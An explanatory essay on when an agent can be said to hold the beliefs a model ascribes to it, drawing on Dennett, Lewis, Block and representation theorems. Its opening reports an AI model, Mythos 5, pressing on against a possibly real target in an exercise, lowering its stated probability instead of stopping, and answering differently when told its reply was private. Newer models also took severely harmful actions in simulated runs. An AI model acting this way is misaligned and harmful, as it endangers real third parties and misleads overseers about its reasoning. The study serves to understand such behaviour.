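| Claude Mythos 5 | Unambiguous statement that the target is real | Never continues by the original route |
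| Internal research model | Company's name and details made to look fake | Stops in 0% of replays, down from 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Its own reasoning begins by saying the target is real | Stops in 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Further evidence that the company is real | Still engages with the target in about 67%, compared with 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | Engages in about 23%, mostly only to read |

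Low concern explains the first two rows for Mythos 5 better than a sincere belief that it was in a simulation. Signs that the target was real changed its statements but not its actions, and it stopped only when it was nearly certain. This inference is not conclusive, because a model can say that a target may be real while giving this a probability of only 1%. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the probability at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% instead of stopping.

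The internal model's behaviour depended more clearly on whether it believed the target was real. Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was a real company, and its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. An observer who tested only whether Opus 4.7 believed it was in a simulation would have missed the belief that affected its behaviour.

Mythos 5's stated belief also seems not to have followed the evidence. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. When researchers paused the transcript and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged them in up to 88% of answers soon after it had settled on its plan, but in almost none later on. A Bayesian with a fixed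 goal would have acknowledged them more often over that time, because the evidence that the systems were real had grown.

Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. If the wish to finish a task changes what a model believes, p depends on the value of finishing. Neither a false belief nor a lack of concern alone then fully explains the model's behavior.

A tendency to continue earlier actions may also explain some of the behaviour. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier, although the model had the same information in both cases. A fit with a term for repeating earlier actions, like the one Abels and colleagues use, could account for some of this effect without changing the ascribed belief or the ascribed weight on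 avoiding harm.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on the supposed audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question said that the reply would stay private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that translate activations into words sometimes described the environment as real while the model's reasoning described it as simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, partly because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

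In a more direct test, an experimenter could tell the model that there is a 1%, 10% or 50% chance that the target is real, check that it accepts the figure, and find the probability at which it stops. They could also make stopping more attractive. When Anthropic gave the internal model a way to end the task without penalty, it always ended the task within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that it had continued partly because it had no acceptable way to give up.

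In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These two did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In those runs, a careful model that had recognised the simulation could have made the same choice as a reckless one.

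## Judging whether the agent has the ascribed beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent has the beliefs that a model ascribes to it, even when the model predicts all of the agent's choices, including those left out of the fitting, and the observer has ruled out rival models. This matters in practice because two agents that make the same choices today can behave very differently when a part breaks or the task changes.

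### A useful summary or a real pattern

*Instrumentalists* regard the ascribed beliefs as a way to summarise and predict behaviour. Their best argument is that two agents with the same protocol make the same choices, so claiming that only one of them really has beliefs does not help predict those choices.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended what he called mild realism about beliefs, though many critics count him as an instrumentalist. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a part of the object, but it deserves to be taken seriously because it helps physicists represent real forces. He contrasted it with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

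Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. His examples are pictures of 900 dots in which each row repeats ten black dots and ten white ones, except that a computer has changed some dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the errors, plus a few to describe the black and white bars. If 25% are wrong, the errors take about 730 bits, and if half are wrong, they take all 900, so no pattern is left.

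The same arithmetic applies to choices. Suppose a commuter cycles on about half of 900 days and takes the bus on the rest. A model that predicts 75% of these choices shortens the record to about 730 bits plus the length of the model. A model that assigns utility 1 to whatever the commuter did each day doesn't shorten the record, because the model itself contains the whole record.

Compression shows that the choices have a pattern, but not that beliefs and preferences are the right terms for it. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, which has no preferences, describes the choices almost as briefly as the sensible model does. Dennett similarly imagines two people betting on the next dot, one using a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with few. If both get rich, he accepts that both patterns are real and that there may be no ground for calling one right and the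 other wrong.

Dennett also argues that we need to ascribe beliefs and goals even when we know enough about the parts. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Nothing is hidden, so anyone can calculate the future exactly. But some huge arrangement of cells would work as a computer playing chess against itself, and someone who knew only the rule could calculate every step without recognising the chess. To predict the computer's next move from the rule, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who treats it as a chess player only has to find a good move.

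*Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how much realism this amounts to, and proposes a stricter criterion based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can interpret the system that way. The criterion would rule out interpreting a rock as a chess player if the program had to supply all the moves itself. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects to the compression criterion itself, arguing that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed records of detailed behaviour.

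### Being best interpreted as a believer

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a person could work out what the person believes and wants. As Elliott (2021) explains in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, the interpreter looks for a scheme that assigns mental states to physical states, such as brain states. In the best scheme, the physical states relate to one another, to the senses and to action as the corresponding mental states do according to everyday psychology. The person has whatever beliefs the best scheme assigns. If several schemes tie for best, there is no fact about which of them is right.

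The main argument for this view is that everyday psychology gives the word "belief" its meaning. If a state does what we expect a belief to do, and does it better than any other state, it needs nothing more to count as a belief.

Lewis used more than choices to ascribe beliefs and desires. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, describes two of his principles. *Rationalisation* favours beliefs and desires that make the person's behaviour sensible. *Charity* favours beliefs that are reasonable given the person's evidence, and basic desires that make sense for such a being with such a life. Charity can distinguish between models that fit the same choices. One of the models that fitted the sweater policy described the wearer as 98% sure of cold weather. If the wearer has just walked through a heatwave, charity counts heavily against that model.

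Lewis thought that even a person's evidence and choices together would leave many rival interpretations. He therefore held that only some systems of belief and desire are eligible, meaning that a person could have them. An observer who follows him has to justify these restrictions as well as the interpretation's fit with the evidence and choices.

### The lookup table and the remote-controlled body

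Other philosophers hold that an agent has the ascribed beliefs only if its choices have the right inner causes. Dennett describes Jerry Fodor as holding that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour is also a pattern of structures in the brain. The best argument for this requirement is that a belief is supposed to explain a choice by helping to cause it. If the belief did not help cause the choice, the explanation is false, even if it predicts the choice well.

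Ned Block (1981) gave the best-known example for this position in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time. When a judge types a remark, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. Its answers could be as good as those of an intelligent person. Block concluded that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

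Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) describes a body that behaves like a human being but is controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer holds a list of what a typical person would do given any past history and present stimulation. An observer who saw only the body would ascribe ordinary human beliefs to it.

The most common reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. If a judge could type any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns could go 10⁹⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that the machine only has to be possible in principle to refute a behavioural definition of intelligence. This seems right about definitions, but the table's size still matters as evidence about real agents. An agent of ordinary size that responds sensibly in a vast range of situations cannot be using a complete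 table.

A small agent can store all its choices in a table. For the robot with 20 places where the can might be, the full table takes up about 131 kilobytes. One robot could look up its choices in that table while another computed them from 40 utilities. As long as both work properly, we can't tell them apart by their choices.

Faults would separate the two robots. Corrupting one row of the first robot's table changes one choice, whereas corrupting the second robot's utility for the worst mistake may change its choice in any of the roughly half a million information states that include that place. A change in the task would also separate them, because a designer could change the second robot's preferences by replacing a few numbers but would have to rewrite much of the first robot's table. An instrumentalist can accept all this and ascribe different models to the two robots once the observer's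 predictions have to cover faults and redesigns.

Both robots' behaviour contains the same pattern by Dennett's compression criterion, since the same 40 numbers generate it. Lewis's view is harder to apply. An interpreter could assign a system of beliefs to each position in Block's list, and the machine would move from one position to the next in the way those beliefs ought to change. Interpretivists can accept that the machine has beliefs, or they can demand more of its inner organisation, which brings them closer to Fodor's view.

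Whether Peacocke's body has the ascribed beliefs depends largely on where the modeller draws the boundary of the agent. The body alone doesn't base its choices on its own senses and memory, as an observer could discover by blocking the radio signal. The body and the computer together do, but they form another lookup table. If people on Mars steered the body instead, its behaviour would certainly be based on beliefs, but the beliefs would belong to those people.

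### What a representation theorem leaves open

Savage's theorem and others like it assign a unique set of probabilities to anyone whose preferences meet their conditions, so they can seem to avoid these problems. Some philosophers have proposed that these probabilities simply are the person's degrees of belief.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reply that a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and thinks a certain plan would endanger her, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs, because it derives beliefs only from preferences.

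The theorem's uniqueness also applies only to probabilities. Other numbers can fit the same choices if the agent combines them with utilities in another way. Meacham and Weisberg's example replaces each probability p with f = 1/(1 − p) − 2. Suppose a commuter's choices fit a probability of 0.75 for dry weather and 0.25 for wet. The new numbers are 2 and about −0.67, which can't be probabilities because one is above 1 and the other is negative. But an agent that stored them and weighted each outcome by 1 − 1/(f + 2) would recover 0.75 and 0.25 and make the same choices as the commuter.

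Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief*, concluded from such alternatives that only what they all share is real. They all share the same order of likelihood, so it is a fact that the commuter considers dry weather more likely than wet, but not that the commuter considers it three times as likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this view leaves out too much. People hesitate longer over some bets than others, and part of the reason seems to be how far apart their degrees of belief are.

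Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, described a Zen monk who gazes at Mount Everest and believes that it is there, but is indifferent among all things. Elliott's formula for measuring belief by betting shows the difficulty. If a bet pays $1 when p is true and nothing otherwise, then

P(p) = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

Someone who values the bet two-thirds of the way from nothing to $1 believes p to degree 2/3. For the monk, all the utilities are equal, so the formula gives 0/0 and any degree of belief fits.

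Elliott answers that the monk example refutes only the claim that a person's present preferences always determine their beliefs, and that the leading defenders of the approach probably never held it. Frank Ramsey, who proved an early theorem of this kind, thought of belief as a cause of preference. He and Savage offered ways to measure belief in people whose preferences meet strict conditions, which the monk's do not. Patrick Maher, who holds that a person's beliefs are those that make the best sense of their preferences, could use further criteria to choose between beliefs that make equally good sense of them. Lewis can appeal to charity, which favours ascribing a belief in Everest to a man who is looking at it.

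Lewis's later view also handles the Holmes case. On this view, a physical state counts as a particular belief because of what it *typically* does, even if it does something else in one unusual person. If the blow put Holmes into states that typically make people act like Moriarty, he has Moriarty's beliefs even though he doesn't act on them.

Meacham and Weisberg object more generally that identifying the theorem's probabilities with beliefs requires an extra assumption. If the assumption is empirical, the evidence is against it. Many people will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. An observer could explain this by saying they place extra utility on saving money on groceries, but utility would then be merely "the residue of preference once belief is factored out". Saying that expected utility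 theory is approximately right doesn't help either, because other theories of the same kind predict people's choices better. One could make the weaker claim that the probabilities *would* be people's beliefs if their preferences met the theorem's conditions, but nobody has evidence about such people.

If the assumption is instead a definition, evidence cannot refute it, but we learn little from it about belief in the ordinary sense. People who violate the conditions would have no degrees of belief at all, and everyone else would maximise expected utility by definition.

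Elliott partly answers this by noting that almost all the rival theories keep a strong connection between how firmly someone believes p and how much they value a bet on it. The betting formula may therefore get something fundamental right even if people don't follow it exactly. This also gives a reason to prefer 2/3 to the alternative, 1, because 2/3 is where the bet's value lies between the other two. The argument supports giving preferences special importance, but it doesn't justify reading beliefs off choices alone. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott agrees with Lewis that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires. An observer who wants to claim more than "this agent can be represented as believing p" therefore needs evidence about the agent's history or inner states.

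### Agents that cannot think everything through

Dennett recommends first assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, then revising downwards as circumstances require. Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, shares Dennett's general outlook but doubts that anyone can make these revisions in a principled way. A perfectly rational student who knew the rules of logic would get full marks in a first-year exam, but few students do. Dennett can treat a slip, such as giving the wrong change, as a malfunction that needs no explanation in terms of beliefs. But a student who runs out of time has not malfunctioned, and might have found the answer with another ten minutes.

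An observer might ascribe to the agent everything that follows from its beliefs, except what takes too much reasoning to reach. Jago objects that the cut-off would differ from one topic to another. A mathematician who has spent months on a theorem will have reasoned much further about it than about anything else. The observer also can't tell from the beliefs alone how the agent reached them. Suppose an observer needs to ascribe three beliefs to explain what someone does: that it is raining, that the path is wet, and that if it is raining the path is wet. The person may have inferred that the path is wet from the other two beliefs. But in classical logic the conditional also follows from the path being wet, so the person could have inferred the conditional instead.

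In Jago's alternative, the observer first ascribes only simple beliefs that the agent's own observations support, including observations of what others report. The observer then chooses rules of inference that the agent could plausibly use and draws a tree in which each step adds one new conclusion. Next, the observer finds the shortest path through the tree to a set of beliefs that explains the behaviour. If that path has δ steps, the agent counts as believing whatever it could infer in δ steps.

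For example, suppose a commuter sees that a river gauge is red. The commuter has learned from notices that a red gauge means the path is flooded, that a flooded path sends everyone over the bridge, and that a crowded bridge is slow. The commuter avoids the path but allows no extra time for the bridge, and arrives late. An observer can explain this behaviour by assuming that the commuter made only the first inference. The observer therefore ascribes the belief that the path is flooded, but not the belief that the bridge will be slow, which takes three inferences. A perfectly rational commuter would have made all three, so an observer who assumed perfect rationality might have to explain the late arrival by supposing that the commuter did not care about being on time.

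This is an improvement for agents with limited time or memory, but it gives the observer more to choose. In one set of rules that Jago considers, the step from "if p then q" to "if not q then not p" takes seven inferences, but it would take only one if the observer added a rule for it. A larger δ with weaker rules can therefore match the same choices as a smaller δ with stronger ones. Jago says that the choice of δ is often imprecise. He also concedes that it seems odd to ascribe "the path is flooded" and "if the path is flooded, everyone uses the bridge" without also ascribing "everyone uses the bridge". He suggests dealing with the mathematician by counting only inferences relevant to the behaviour, which requires a measure of relevance. If an AI system reasons by known rules, the observer can at least use those rules instead of guessing them.

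### Evidence from inside the agent

Evidence from inside the agent would be most convincing if an experimenter could find an internal variable that tracks the ascribed belief, change it, and see the choice change as the model predicts. In the earlier maze example, the agent may be at P or Q. If it assigns P probability x, going left is worth 4x on average and going right is worth 2 − x, so it should go left when x is above 0.4.

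Suppose an internal variable seems to represent x and is now 0.5. If it does represent x, lowering it to 0.45 should not change the agent's choice, but lowering it to 0.35 should make the agent go right. If the experimenter then tells the agent that going right at Q is worth 3 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 0.5, so lowering the variable to 0.45 should now make the agent go right too. The variable should also rise when a false sign makes P look likely, even if the agent is at Q. If it doesn't, it may represent the agent's actual position rather than its belief.

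Being able to decode the belief is much weaker evidence, because a lookup table's current position can record everything the agent has observed, and a good enough classifier could calculate x from it. Moving the agent to another position in the table could also change its choice in the right way. But a table made for one set of rewards would give the wrong answer when the rewards changed, unless its makers had added rows for the new rewards. If an agent uses the same variable with many different goals, that variable works much more like a belief.

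The 2026 maze study by Okcu and colleagues partly carried out such a test, but editing the language model's activations had limited effect on its moves. The probes may have found information that the model did not use, or the model may have used it but the edit left other copies unchanged. Inserting reasoning from another decision did redirect the model, but that reasoning could have contained a plan as well as a belief, so the result is inconclusive. The fitted values also predicted the moves too poorly to forecast reliably how a change in belief should change the choice.

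On Fodor's view, a thorough search that found no variable representing the belief would be strong evidence that the agent lacked it. It would not settle the question for Dennett, who holds that many small processes can together produce behaviour that fits a belief without any one of them representing it. In the same way, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.
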